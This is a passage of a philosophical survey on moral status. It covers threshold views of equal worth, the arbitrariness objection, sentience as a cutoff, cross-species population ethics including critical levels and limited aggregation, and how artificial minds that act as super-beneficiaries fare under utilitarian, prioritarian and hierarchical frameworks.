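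Christopher Nathan objects that requiring opacity respect could rule out many of the assessments people normally make of one another. Carter replies in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019) by distinguishing two versions of the view. On the first, only the state owes people opacity respect. On the second, individuals must also ignore differences in one another's basic capacities for agency, and the state must ignore differences in some less basic capacities too. Either version would presumably let an employer test an accountant's arithmetic.

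It is harder to explain why opacity respect starts at the threshold. Assessing how well a dog can plan doesn't insult the dog. If people deserve opacity respect because they are agents, one might expect better agents to deserve more of it. Carter could answer that giving better agents more would require assessing them, which opacity respect forbids. This is a good reason for equality among those who deserve opacity respect, but it doesn't explain who deserves it. Someone still has to assess a being's capacities to find out whether it is above the threshold, and explain why the threshold belongs there.

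Opacity respect may also conflict with some ways of identifying the worse off. Carter says his view rules out several of the things that egalitarians want to equalise. A likely example is welfare as a share of each person's own capacity, because a government would have to estimate each person's mental capacities to measure it.

### McMahan's two tiers

McMahan proposed a threshold for the ethics of killing in his 2002 book. McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, calls it the "threshold of respect" and describes the view as two-tiered. Below the threshold, the wrongness of killing a being depends on the strength of its *time-relative interest* in continuing to live. This is roughly how much reason it has now to care about its future, given how closely its present mind is connected to its later one. Persons, who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational, are above the threshold.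 They have equal worth, and killing them is wrong because it fails to respect that worth.

On this view, all wrongful killings of innocent persons are equally wrong if the killers' intentions and other facts about their agency are the same. The victim's age, temperament and intelligence make no difference. A dog is below the threshold, so someone may kill one dog to protect stronger interests of other dogs, but nobody may kill a person to save any number of dogs.

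### What is equal above the line

Two persons can be equal in the weight of each unit of their welfare, in how wrong it is to kill them, or in their rights. Suppose that, in the three-being case, the human and the artificial mind are persons and the dog is not. The human and the artificial mind could then be equal in one of these respects without being equal in all of them.

Arneson describes a view he calls *Threshold Utilitarianism*, which gives extra weight to the welfare of beings above the cutoff. If the weight s is 1 for persons and 0.2 for dogs, spending the budget on the human has a weighted value of 4, compared with 0.8 for the dog and 40 for the artificial mind. The human and the mind have equal status, but the mind still gets the whole budget because it gains ten times as much.

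Suppose the human would lose 30 units of welfare by dying and the mind would lose 300. If their equality means only that each unit of welfare counts the same for both, killing the mind is ten times as bad. On McMahan's two-tier view, the two killings are equally wrong. Now suppose that killing the human is the only way to save the mind. Counting units equally favours killing him, because 300 units outweigh 30. If each has an equally strong right not to be killed, nobody may kill either to save the other.

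An equal right to help might also change who gets the budget. McMahan imagines a runaway train that someone can divert onto one of two tracks, with a 20-year-old trapped on one and a 90-year-old on the other. Many liberals would toss a coin instead of comparing how much each person has to lose. Tossing a coin for the budget would lower the expected gain from 40 to 22. That loss may be too large to accept when nobody's life is at stake, so a believer in equal rights needs to say which kinds of help those rights cover.

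Equal rights also don't entail that all killings are equally wrong. Surgeons may not take the organs of a man with one minute to live, but many people would think it even worse to take those of a man with decades left. McMahan mentions a related argument by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Making someone unconscious for a year is clearly worse than doing it for a day, because the victim loses more conscious life. Death also takes away conscious life, so it is hard to see why the amount lost should matter in one case but not the other. This is a strong objection to the claim that all killings of persons are equally wrong, but it doesn't count against the claim that all persons have a right not to be killed.

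The two-tier view concerns killing, so it leaves open whether a dog's pain counts for less than a person's. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, presents a case that he thinks intuitively supports the claim that reasons to prevent suffering vary with the victim's status. Arneson, in *Basic equality, substantive equality, consequentialism, and priority*, accepts such a difference. He holds that if he and his neighbour get equal pleasure from a bowl of granola, their pleasures count equally, but if his cat gets just as much pleasure from its kibble, the cat's pleasure counts for less.

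### The objection from arbitrariness

Suppose we could score rational agency from 0 to 100, and everyone who scores at least 50 has full moral status. Lena scores 49, Marc 51 and Nina 95. Marc has full status and Lena doesn't, although they are only 2 points apart. Marc and Nina have the same status, although they are 44 points apart. The objection is roughly this:

1. Some beings have a higher moral status than others because they have more of some mental capacity, such as rational agency.
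2. This capacity comes in degrees, with no natural break at which to put a threshold.
3. If a small difference in capacity affects status at one point on the scale, a larger difference elsewhere should affect it at least as much, unless something justifies treating the two differently.
4. A status threshold attaches a large difference in status to a tiny difference in capacity at the line, and none to much larger differences above it.
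5. Nothing justifies treating these differences so differently.
6. So the threshold is arbitrary.

Carter rejects the fifth premise. He can reply that if we respect Marc and Nina, we should not compare them, but his reply about Lena is weaker.

A defender could also say that the line is thick. Beings well below it are clearly not persons, beings well above it clearly are, and there is no definite answer for those in between, who would include both Lena and Marc. Arneson accepts that a threshold can be thick, but he thinks its location still looks arbitrary and that a thick line doesn't explain why differences above it are irrelevant. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* also rejects the reply that thresholds are merely vague, and instead defends a "moderate discontinuity view", on which crossing a threshold changes a being's status moderately rather than radically. This view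 weakens the fourth premise as it applies to Lena and Marc, but it doesn't explain why Marc and Nina are equal.

### Arneson's challenge

Someone could reject the second premise by finding a capacity that a being either has or lacks. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other agents in having *second-order volitions*, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Arneson imagines two kinds of deer that are alike except that one kind, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its usual desire to graze and wants that desire to stop. Deer of that kind have a second-order volition, but hardly anyone would call them persons.

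A follower of Immanuel Kant might choose the capacity to set goals instead. Arneson replies by imagining a being that sets a goal three times in its life, once per decade, and always the goal of having lunch now. If the capacity to set goals is all-or-nothing, this being has it as fully as anyone. The ability that seems to matter is choosing sensible goals at a reasonable pace and responding well to complicated reasons, and it comes in degrees.

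Basing equal status on a conscientious effort to do what one thinks is right has the same problem, because people differ in how well they resist temptation, and Arneson expects that they also differ in their ability to try.

Arneson then grants the defender of a cutoff a line so thick that the difference between its two edges is obviously important. Beings whose capacities fall inside the line are near-persons, and those just above it are marginal persons. Someone might claim that the difference between a marginal person and a very perceptive saint matters as much for moral status as the difference between a near-person and a marginal person. Arneson finds no satisfactory account of what is wrong with this claim.

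People are so bad at judging one another's capacities that governments have good reason to avoid ranking citizens. But this doesn't fully explain the belief in equality, since Arneson notes that people believe in equal rights even when nobody disputes that one person is less intelligent than another. In a later draft, he asks why Einstein and Mother Teresa don't have a higher status than he does if his own greater capacity for rational agency gives him a higher status than his cat. He admits that he has no adequate answer but keeps his belief in equality because he finds it overwhelmingly plausible. That is reasonable for a firm conviction, but it doesn't help anyone decide which beings belong above the cutoff, because people's convictions about that differ.

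Christiano (2014) describes two responses to differences in rational capacity among persons. One is to admit that these differences create some inequality of status, while people remain equal in another respect. For example, two people could have equal rights even if units of their welfare had different weights. The other is to treat differences above the threshold like differences in natural talent, which don't affect anyone's status but may call for some redistribution. This comparison makes equality easier to accept, because a talented person does not usually seem to deserve more welfare. But an opponent can ask why differences below the threshold are not also like differences in talent.

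Differences in rational capacity may also seem less important than other differences between people. McMahan asked his students to choose between saving a virtuous person and an unrepentant murderer of the same age who had served his punishment and was no longer dangerous. All of them thought one should save the virtuous person. If differences above the cutoff do matter, these answers suggest that the ones that matter to people are partly moral.

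### An intermediate status

McMahan considers adding a second threshold to avoid a sudden jump in status. Individuals below the lower threshold are conscious but clearly lack self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy. We may weigh their interests against one another by strength alone. Individuals above the upper threshold have "maximum inviolability": we may sacrifice them only to prevent a vastly greater harm to other innocent persons. Individuals between the two thresholds have an intermediate status, and their protection gets stronger as their capacities increase.

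For example, the lines might be at 30 and 70 on the scale above. Suppose the number of similar individuals that a killing must save to be justified rises steadily from 1 at a score of 30 to 1,000 at 70, and then stays there. At 69 the number is about 975, so a child who passes 70 gains only slightly more protection. This fits the gradual development of children's minds. Very young children, many people with severe cognitive impairments and some of the more intelligent animals would have intermediate status, though McMahan allows that children may have further protection because of the people they will become.

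But suppose someone could kill one person at 71 to save a very large number of individuals at 69. If this is never permissible, a tiny difference in capacity still makes an enormous difference in protection. If it is permissible when the number is large enough, the upper line no longer protects persons from being sacrificed for those below it. Nina, at 95, would lose that protection too, because everyone above the line is protected equally. McMahan raises this problem himself. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, concludes that an intermediate status does not answer the objection from arbitrariness.

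It also leaves differences above the upper line unexplained. McMahan suggests that aliens with much greater capacities than any human might have even stronger protection than people do. This possibility makes equality among persons harder to explain, because status would rise with capacity up to the human range, stay level across it, and perhaps rise again beyond it.

Some philosophers would place every human above the cutoff, whatever their capacities. On one reading of Rahul Kumar's view, all humans share a rational nature that directs their development, even when something prevents them from becoming rational. McMahan replies that a human fetus could lack the genes for a brain capable of rational thought. Gene therapy might still make that fetus rational, but in principle it might do the same for a kitten. The fetus would have no more inner tendency towards rationality than the kitten.

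McMahan admits that a fully gradual view of status would avoid the problem of thresholds, but he finds its elitism deeply counterintuitive. He can't bring himself to abandon human equality, although he suspects that it rests on "distressingly insecure foundations".

### Sentience as the cutoff

One could instead draw the line where feeling begins. Ebert argues that equal status must depend on a *binary* property, one that a being either has or lacks, and not on having enough of something that comes in degrees. He tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, since there either is or isn't something it is like to be a given animal. That difference seems important in itself, whereas nothing special seems to happen at 50 points of rational agency.

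The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane makes a similar argument in *Sentientist Politics* (2018). Sentient beings have interests, and he thinks an individual either has interests or doesn't, even though individuals differ in how many they have and how strong these are. He concludes that all sentient beings have equal moral worth.

Zuolo replies that both philosophers have constructed a range property without noticing it. The capacity to have interests depends on things that come in degrees, such as memory, the capacity to feel pain and the complexity of the nervous system. A being has the supposedly binary property once it has enough of them, just as a being is a person in Rawls's theory once it has enough of the two moral capacities. Zuolo compares sentience to having money, since we can ask both whether someone has any and how much they have. He thinks a shrimp, if it is sentient, is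 less sentient than a mammal because it has fewer and simpler kinds of experience.

Ebert can accept everything Zuolo says about nervous systems and still hold that consciousness is binary. The load on a bridge can increase gradually until the bridge suddenly collapses, and consciousness might likewise begin suddenly as nervous systems become more complex. A shrimp could also have few experiences and still be fully conscious of each one.

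A binary property might still have no definite boundary in practice. Birch (2022) examines a form of materialism on which consciousness is a physical property that nobody could identify just by analysing the concept. He argues that, if this view is true, the concept of phenomenal consciousness may not pick out a single property. It could refer to a neural property distinctive to mammals, or to a more general way of functioning that many other animals share. There would then be no definite answer to whether birds, fish, insects and octopuses are above the line, and more research on their brains could not provide one.

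Zuolo also quotes a dilemma from a 2015 paper by Arneson. If the basis of equality comes in degrees, differences above the threshold should create unequal status. If it is all-or-nothing, it will be too flimsy to justify equal status. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for instance, gives all living things equal inherent worth because each has a good of its own. This is true of both algae and humans, but it is hard to derive much from it about how to treat either.

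Sentience is a good basis for giving equal weight to equally strong pains, because any being that can feel pain is sentient and its pain matters to it. It is a much weaker basis for claiming that killing a shrimp is as wrong as killing a person, because being able to feel does not give the shrimp plans, an idea of its own future or a will that others could respect. The claim that killing any sentient being is equally wrong therefore needs a further argument, even if sentience does not come in degrees.

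### Whether equal consideration already depends on status

Singer avoids the search for a basis of equal status by applying equality to interests instead of individuals. Zuolo thinks this leaves little equality. To apply Singer's principle, we find out whether a being is sentient, whether it has the interest in question and how strong that interest is, then compare it with other interests. None of these steps assumes that the beings are equal. If two interests happen to be equally strong, giving them the same weight is almost trivial, and Zuolo calls this "equality by coincidence". If we presume they are equally strong because we can't measure their strength, we have only "equality by ignorance", which better measurements could remove.

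He adds that we cannot measure an interest in isolation. To compare his own interest in being fed with a snake's, he would need to know how eating relates to each one's other interests, needs and prospects. He thinks an individual's moral status summarises these relations, so the principle of equal consideration relies on a view about status after all.

Singer can accept that the importance of a meal depends on the rest of a being's life, because the rest of that life affects the size of the interest and so belongs in w. We would need a difference in s only if a person's hunger still counted for more after we had included everything she stood to lose.

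Singer's principle of equal consideration is not trivial, because it conflicts with Arneson's view that his cat's pleasure counts for less than his own even when the two pleasures are exactly equal.

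## Large numbers of beings with small capacities

When one person and one mouse have competing interests, equal consideration usually favours the person, who has more to lose. But a theory that adds up welfare will put animals first once there are enough of them, and people could breed mice by the billion and insects by the trillion.

### From the best human lives to basking lizards

Philosophers usually discuss the Repugnant Conclusion as if it concerned only humans. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, extends it to animals by considering the long line of ancestors between humans and the earliest sentient animals, in which neighbours differ very little. If a slight loss in the quality of lives is always worth accepting for a large enough gain in their number, then small steps down this line, each an improvement, lead from the best human lives to a vast number of primitive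 animals with slight pleasures like those of "cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun".

Parfit also brings in simpler beings because a human life with nothing bad and hardly anything good is hard to picture. In bare surroundings, some people would compose poems in their heads and live fairly well, while others would find life unbearable. A much simpler being could have only slight pleasures without feeling deprived.

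*Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, a 2024 article in *Utilitas*, gives a version with familiar species. Two million chimpanzees, each more than half as happy as a person, have more total happiness than a million people. Four million dogs, each more than half as happy as those chimpanzees, have even more, and so on down to oysters. If an oyster's life had a millionth of the happiness of a person's, just over a trillion oysters would have more total happiness than the million people.

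### Why a prioritarian needs fewer animals

Prioritarianism strengthens this conclusion. A concave g gives the most value to the first units of welfare in each life, and barely good lives contain only those units. With g(w) = √w, a life at 100 has a value of 10 and a life at 1 has a value of 1, so 11 lives at 1 outweigh one life at 100, whereas total utilitarianism requires 101. *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* counts prioritarianism among the views that imply the conclusion, because it also maximises a sum.

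The table gives the number of lives needed to outweigh one life at 100 for several strengths of priority.

| γ | Lives at 1 | Lives at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total utilitarianism) | 101 | 10,001 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 11 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 |

The table includes only values of γ below 1 because at γ = 1 g is the logarithm, which gives a life at welfare 1 no value and a life at 0.5 negative value, although both are worth living. Adding a constant to g does not change the ranking of outcomes if the same beings exist in all of them, but it can when the number of beings varies. A prioritarian who compares populations of different sizes this way therefore needs a g that is zero when welfare is zero.

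Prioritarianism also favours dividing welfare among shorter lives. If g is the square root of lifetime welfare, 100 units in one life are worth 10, but spread evenly over 40 lives they are worth about 63. A prioritarian who wanted only to help the worse off would then have a reason to replace one long-lived animal with a succession of short-lived ones, even if total welfare stayed the same.

A hierarchy of moral status raises the number of beings with small capacities needed to outweigh a human, but enough of them still can. If beings at level 1 have a status of a hundredth, the number rises from 11 to 1,001 for a prioritarian using the square root. Under the capacity-relative formula, the number is 101 if the most welfare they can have is 1 and the most a human can have is 100.

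### Which species turns food into the most welfare

People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion often deny that it has practical consequences. Michael Huemer argues that doubling the human population might more than halve average welfare, so people in the best population would probably still have fairly good lives. Torbjörn Tännsjö points out that the enormous population in Parfit's example is imaginary. Anyone trying to create it would have to control how many children people have, which would be wrong and would probably make people miserable.

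*Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* argues that these answers work much less well for animals. Farms already raise tens of billions of chickens a year, and breeding captive mice doesn't override anyone's choices about having children. The important question then is how much welfare each species produces from a given amount of resources, which the article calls its *efficiency of welfare production*.

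A human eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one human's food would feed 600 mice. Even if a human enjoyed each meal a hundred times as much as a mouse did, the mice would get six times as much pleasure from the same food. Extrapolating from Rethink Priorities' estimates for pigs and chickens, the article assumes that a mouse's feelings can be a quarter as intense as a human's. If the mice and the human were doing equally well relative to their capacities, the mice would together have 150 times as much welfare as the human at any moment. Because a mouse also lives for about 2 years instead of 80, each would have only about 1/160 of the human's lifetime welfare, but other mice would replace it.

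These figures cover only food. Happy mice would also need shelter, space and care, and crowding might spoil their lives, although these problems would have to be very large to cancel the mice's advantage. The result depends more on the theory of welfare. If music, philosophy and friendship add vastly more to a life than simple pleasures do, humans could be the species that produces welfare most efficiently. The best population would then be almost entirely human and leave little room for wilderness. The article describes both the mouse world and the human world as unattractive, partly because each would contain hardly any other species.

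In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) gives that name to the insect version of the problem, and also considers microbes. He finds the conclusion strange but doesn't treat its strangeness as enough to refute utilitarianism. He thinks its immediate consequences are less radical, because many wild insects die soon after hatching, so creating more of them might increase suffering, and because it may be best to help humans first so that they can help insects later. *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* replies that breeding small mammals in captivity would avoid the early deaths. Sebo acknowledges that helping humans first only postpones the surprising result to the distant future.

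Even a very small chance of sentience may be enough for large numbers of simple beings to outweigh a human. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, borrows an example from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which someone engineers flies to feel intense joy for the few hours of their adult lives. He supposes that the flies have a 0.1% chance of being sentient, that each, if sentient, has a millionth of the pleasure in a human life, and that the resources that sustain one human for a day produce 100 million flies. Over a human life of 100,000 days, the flies would have an expected value of 10,000 human lives. (Schwitzgebel gives 1,000, but his figures multiply to 10,000.) Even if the chance of sentience were one in a million, the flies would have ten times the expected value of the human life.

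Schwitzgebel invites readers to treat this as a reason to doubt classical utilitarianism. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) accept that some ethical principles would require a "radical deprioritization" of humanity, but people may find that absurd enough to reject the principles. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post objected that rejecting utilitarianism isn't enough, because anyone who thinks that promoting welfare is very important and that more of it is always better faces the same conclusion. This objection seems right. A view that avoids the conclusion must change how the value of many lives adds up, or limit how far people have to promote that value.

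### Critical levels

One such change is to require more of a life than being worth living before its existence makes the world better. *Critical-level utilitarians* rank outcomes by

V = Σ (w − c)

where the critical level c is the welfare at which an additional life makes the world neither better nor worse. If c is 25, a human life at 60 adds 35, while a life barely worth living subtracts almost 25. No number of drab lives can then outweigh one excellent life.

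But even the best realistic life for the dog in the three-being case, at 20, would make the world worse by 5. Setting c at 1 would let happy dogs add value, but every happy insect would probably still make the world worse. If c is zero, the view is total utilitarianism. One could instead give each species its own critical level. Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, argues that both a universal level and levels relative to species lead to unacceptable results.

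Suppose the level is 25 for humans and 0.001 for mayflies. Adding a mayfly just above its level makes the world better, while adding a person at 24 makes it worse, even though the person has a good life and far more welfare than the mayfly. Williamson concludes that, on such a view, "a single mayfly is better than a large human civilisation" whose members all fall slightly short of the human level.

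Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, prove that views of this kind face a further choice between two bad results, assuming that the levels for humans and animals differ and that neither is negative. The *animal repugnant conclusion* is that enough animals with barely positive welfare are better than any human population, however happy. The *animal sadistic conclusion* is that a world with one human whose life is worse than nothing is better than a world with any sufficiently large number of animals whose lives are worth living.

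The result depends on the animals' critical level. If it is zero, every barely good animal life adds value, and enough of them outweigh any number of excellent human lives. If it is above zero, some animals with lives worth living make the world worse. Suppose the critical levels are 10 for humans and 1 for animals. Adding a human at −5 subtracts 15, while adding an animal at 0.5 subtracts 0.5, so adding 31 such animals is worse than adding the one human. Cato and Ishida show that replacing welfare minus critical level, w − c, with g(w) − g(c), where g is concave, does not avoid the dilemma.

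Raising the animals' level above zero doesn't remove the original problem entirely either. With the same levels, an animal at 1.1 adds 0.1 and a human at 100 adds 90, so 901 such animals still outweigh the human. Cato and Ishida call the general version of this result the strong animal repugnant conclusion.

They are inclined to accept the animal sadistic conclusion and set a lower critical level for humans than for animals. They reject a higher critical level for beings with greater capacities because it implies that a life of middling welfare could be good for the world if it belonged to a human with much lower cognitive capacity, but bad if it belonged to an ordinary human. This is a good objection to a higher level for humans, but it does not require a lower one. Someone who gives all beings equal status would want the same level for both, and would have to address the problem of the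 happy dog.

Cato and Ishida also consider comparing outcomes for humans first and using outcomes for animals only to break ties. This avoids both the animal repugnant conclusion and the animal sadistic conclusion. But the totals for two human populations would almost never be exactly equal, so animals would almost never affect the ranking. The smallest improvement for humans would outweigh the torture of any number of animals. Cato and Ishida concede that the view could be accused of speciesism and suggest restricting it to comparisons between humans and species such as insects.

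### Conditions on adding up across species

Cato and Ishida derive critical levels, which may look arbitrary, from three fairly modest axioms. Under the first, separability, unaffected individuals make no difference to the ranking of populations. Under the second, it doesn't matter which member of a species has which level of welfare. Under the third, for each species, there is at least one population to which someone could add a life of that species without making things better or worse. Together, these axioms imply a constant critical level for each species. If a life's species made no difference once its welfare was fixed, every species would have the same level.

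Ranking outcomes by average welfare violates separability, because beings unaffected by a choice can change whether it counts as making the world better. Suppose every living human is at welfare level 60 and a couple could have a child who would be at 50. If only humans are counted, the child lowers the average, so the birth makes the world worse on this view. If trillions of insects at level 1 are also counted, the average is about 1 and the child raises it, so the same birth makes the world better, even though it doesn't affect the insects. This problem is much worse across species than among people, because good lives for different species lie at very different levels of welfare.

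A weaker axiom requires separability only between species. Unaffected insects could then make no difference to choices about humans, although other unaffected humans still might. With impartiality between species and some other conditions, this axiom supports summing g(w) over all individuals. That sum leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion unless one subtracts a critical level.

It also counts against the idea that each extra happy animal adds less value when there are already many. Parfit objects that suffering can't work this way, because one more being's agony is no less bad when billions already suffer. If only the value of happy lives diminished, a large population could become worse as it grew, even if its members still had far more happiness than suffering overall.

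### Goods that slight pleasures cannot outweigh

Parfit would instead deny that quantity can always make up for quality. On his view, the existence of enough people with excellent lives is *lexically better* than that of any number of beings with only slight pleasures. Each additional lizard makes the world better by at least as much as the one before, but no number of lizards makes it as good as a world with enough excellent human lives.

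The step-by-step argument seems to rule this out, because there should be some step at which greater numbers stop making up for a tiny loss of quality. Parfit replies that very different lives are often only imprecisely comparable. A fairly successful writer's life may be no worse than a doctor's, and the doctor's no worse than a slightly more successful writer's, even though the first writer's life is worse than the second's. Similarly, each larger population of slightly simpler beings could be neither better nor worse than the one before it, while a population much further along the sequence is worse than the first.

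Parfit's view requires a surprising judgment about lives near the top of the scale. He imagines one group of people at 101 and another, a million times as large, at 95. If everyone were at 99 instead, about one person in a million would lose 2 units and everyone else would gain 4. Parfit has to say that this would not be an improvement, because the best lives would be slightly less good. He admits that this claim is not plausible in itself but finds it easier to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. Prioritarians would find it particularly hard to accept, since the people who gain are worse off than those who lose. Fanciullo argues in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that Parfit's view still has objectionable implications.

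The view is also about goods, so it doesn't imply that human interests always come before relieving animal suffering. Someone could think that no number of basking lizards is as valuable as one life with music and love, and still think that the torture of enough lizards would be worse than the loss of one such life.

### Whether tiny benefits can outweigh a life

A similar problem arises when all the beings already exist and a donor has to choose whom to help. Many people would save a life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, although they would prevent enough cases of permanent paralysis instead of saving one life. This is *limited aggregation*, the view that benefits can add up to outweigh a larger one only if each is large enough in comparison. Lohmar considers whether it shows that humans always come before animals with very small capacities:

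1. Some species have a capacity for lifetime welfare that is tiny compared with the human one, for instance less than 0.1% of it.
2. So even the greatest benefit to one of their members is tiny compared with saving a human life.
3. No number of benefits can outweigh a benefit to someone else if each of them is tiny in comparison.
4. So no number of benefits to these animals can outweigh saving a human life.

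The argument does not cover the mice with 1/160 of a human's lifetime welfare, because 1/160 is about 0.6%, which is above Lohmar's figure of 0.1%. It is more likely to apply to some insects.

Lohmar rejects the third premise by imagining a species whose capacity for welfare is so large that ours is tiny in comparison. If the premise were true, no number of human lives could outweigh the life of one member of that species. Suppose saving one such being would do a million times as much good as saving one human, and the same resources could save a billion humans. Saving the humans would do a thousand times as much good in total, but the premise would still require saving the one being. Even someone who would give everything to a utility monster could reject this, because the humans gain more in total.

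Lohmar also has two arguments for letting small animals' interests compete with human lives. The first appeals to fairness. Donors can nearly always use their money to save human lives, so if small animals' interests could never outweigh a human life, donors should never help these animals, however little it cost. Even spending a minute to free a trapped bee might be wrong, since such minutes add up to enough time to help a human. His comparison with disabled people applies here too, since preferring one healthy life to any number of disabled lives would be obviously unfair.

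The second argument appeals to empathy. A bee's life may be tiny by human standards, but it is all the bee has. Bees may be unable to think about this, so Lohmar asks what perspective would be appropriate for a being with that much welfare at stake. The argument gives a reason not to dismiss the bee's life as one would a headache, but it doesn't show how many bees it takes to outweigh a person.

Lohmar tentatively proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough compared with the competing benefit, either in absolute terms or as a share of what the recipient is capable of. On his proposal, enough relevant benefits can outweigh the competing one. Assume again that curing a headache does as much good as saving a bee.

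| Smaller benefits | Competing benefit | Large enough in absolute terms? | Large enough as a share of capacity? | Can enough of them outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curing headaches | One human life | No | No | No |
| Curing headaches | One bee's life | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saving human lives | One life in the high-welfare species | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saving bees' lives | One human life | No | Yes | Yes |

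Each result is plausible on its own, but together they can form a circle. Suppose that saving a human does as much good as saving a million bees. If a donor should choose the greater total benefit whenever the benefits are relevant to each other, she should cure three million headaches rather than save two million bees, and save two million bees rather than one human. But she should save the human rather than cure the headaches. A defender could say that a benefit counts only if it is relevant to the greatest benefit at stake among all the options. When all three options are available, a human life is at stake, so the headaches don't count and the donor should save the bees. The circle remains when she faces the options two at a time.

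### What a defender of limited aggregation can say

A defender of human priority could set an absolute threshold above which every benefit is relevant. If saving a human life were above it and saving a bee below it, human lives could count against those of the high-welfare species, but bees' lives could not count against ours. Lohmar finds this suspiciously convenient, because members of the high-welfare species would presumably set the threshold above any benefit a human could receive. The defender could instead claim that some human goods are lexically better than anything a bee can have. But the high-welfare species might have goods that are lexically better than ours, and few people would then accept that this species had absolute priority over humans.

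Another possibility, suggested by Alex Voorhoeve, is to give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. A benefit to an animal with very little welfare might then become relevant. But curing the headaches of people with equally little welfare might also become relevant, even if they were capable of much more and had merely been unlucky. Lohmar leaves open whether capacity or actual welfare is the better standard.

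The defender can give a better answer by appealing to a status threshold. If humans and members of the high-welfare species are all persons, one could hold that saving any person's life is relevant to saving any other's, however much more welfare one of them has to lose. Bees are not persons, so saving their lives would not be relevant to saving a person's. This explains the difference between the two cases without measuring every benefit on a human scale, and it fits McMahan's belief that persons have equal worth despite their unequal capacities. But it relies on the disputed line between persons and other beings. It also still implies that donors who could always save another person should never save bees, no matter how many they could save for the same money.

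## Artificial minds under each framework

Insects can outweigh a person in a sum of welfare because there are so many of them. A single artificial mind could do the same if it had enough welfare, but nobody knows whether any existing AI system has any. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) finds weak evidence of consciousness in basic language models and no sign of good or bad feelings. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes how far apart experts are on AI consciousness. Sebo and Robert Long argue that people owe consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, while Anil Seth thinks consciousness depends on biological mechanisms, not on computation alone. Schwitzgebel wrote in 2026 that neither the experts nor anyone else knows the answer.

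Disagreement about what welfare is adds to the uncertainty. On some theories, a computer could have welfare without consciousness, because it could have preferences, in the sense of goals that explain its behaviour, without feeling anything. These questions don't arise in the three-being case, where the artificial mind is stipulated to be sentient and to have a welfare of 500.

### From the utility monster to the super-beneficiary

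Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains more well-being from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so utilitarianism would require them to sacrifice everything to it. Parfit replied that the example is less convincing because nobody can imagine such a being's life even dimly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom suggest engineers may one day be able to build something like the monster.

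"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" distinguishes two kinds of being and avoids calling either a "monster". A *super-beneficiary* turns resources into welfare far more efficiently than any human. A *super-patient* has a higher moral status than humans, so its interests count for more than equally large human interests.

A digital mind could become a super-beneficiary without feeling unimaginable bliss. It might run thousands of times faster than a human brain and so live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It might also need far less energy than a human. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 months of life instead of one.

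Artificial minds may also be able to feel more intense pleasure. A few moments in a fire can destroy an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal improves them nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution therefore made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and engineers would not have to copy this asymmetry.

Another route is to give a mind preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting someone to press a red button once. Few people would think pressing the button gives the mind a wonderful life, so this example may only discredit the theory of welfare behind it. But a designer could also give a digital mind ordinary desires for friendship and knowledge and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources.

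### Comparing 40 units with 4

In the three-being case, spending the whole budget on one being would give the artificial mind 40 units of welfare, or the human or the dog 4. The mind is a super-beneficiary because it gains ten times as much welfare from the same money. The table shows how much each gain is worth for different strengths of priority to the worse off. At γ = 0.5, the function is √w.

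| γ | Dog, 16 to 20 | Human, 60 to 64 | Artificial mind, 500 to 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total utilitarianism) | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.472 | 0.254 | 0.877 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.00104 | 0.00015 |

Between the human and the artificial mind, a total utilitarian favours the mind by 10 to 1, and a prioritarian who uses the square root favours it by about 3.5 to 1. The mind is only narrowly ahead at γ = 1, and the human takes priority above about γ = 1.08. At γ = 2, the human is favoured by about 7 to 1, and even raising the mind to its maximum of 1,000 would be worth slightly less than the human's 4 units. Prioritarians already put the dog before the human, and once γ reaches 1 they put it before the mind too.

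A strong prioritarian therefore seems to have an answer to the utility monster, but only because this mind already has a very good life. Suppose another artificial mind is at 10 and would also gain 40 units from the budget. Its gain would outweigh the human's by about 15 to 1 with the square root and about 77 to 1 at γ = 2. A badly off super-beneficiary has a stronger claim under prioritarianism than under total utilitarianism.

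One could try to avoid the problem by never creating such minds. A total utilitarian would consider this a terrible waste, but someone who thinks we have no duty to create happy beings could refuse to build them, especially if they would take resources from people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this reason no longer applies once the minds exist. On a simple utilitarian view, people would then have to give them everything, even if humanity perished.

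### Hierarchy and the status threshold

Kagan's hierarchy gives people's claims more weight than those of mice, but it gives the claims of greater minds more weight still. If status is proportional to capacity, the artificial mind has a status of 10 and the human a status of 1. The table again compares the places where status can enter the formula, using the same square root.

| Where status enters | Artificial mind's 40 units | Human's 4 units | Ratio |
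|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.877 | 0.254 | 3.5 |
| Multiplier only | 8.77 | 0.254 | 35 |
| Level only | 2.77 | 0.254 | 11 |
| Both | 27.7 | 0.254 | 109 |

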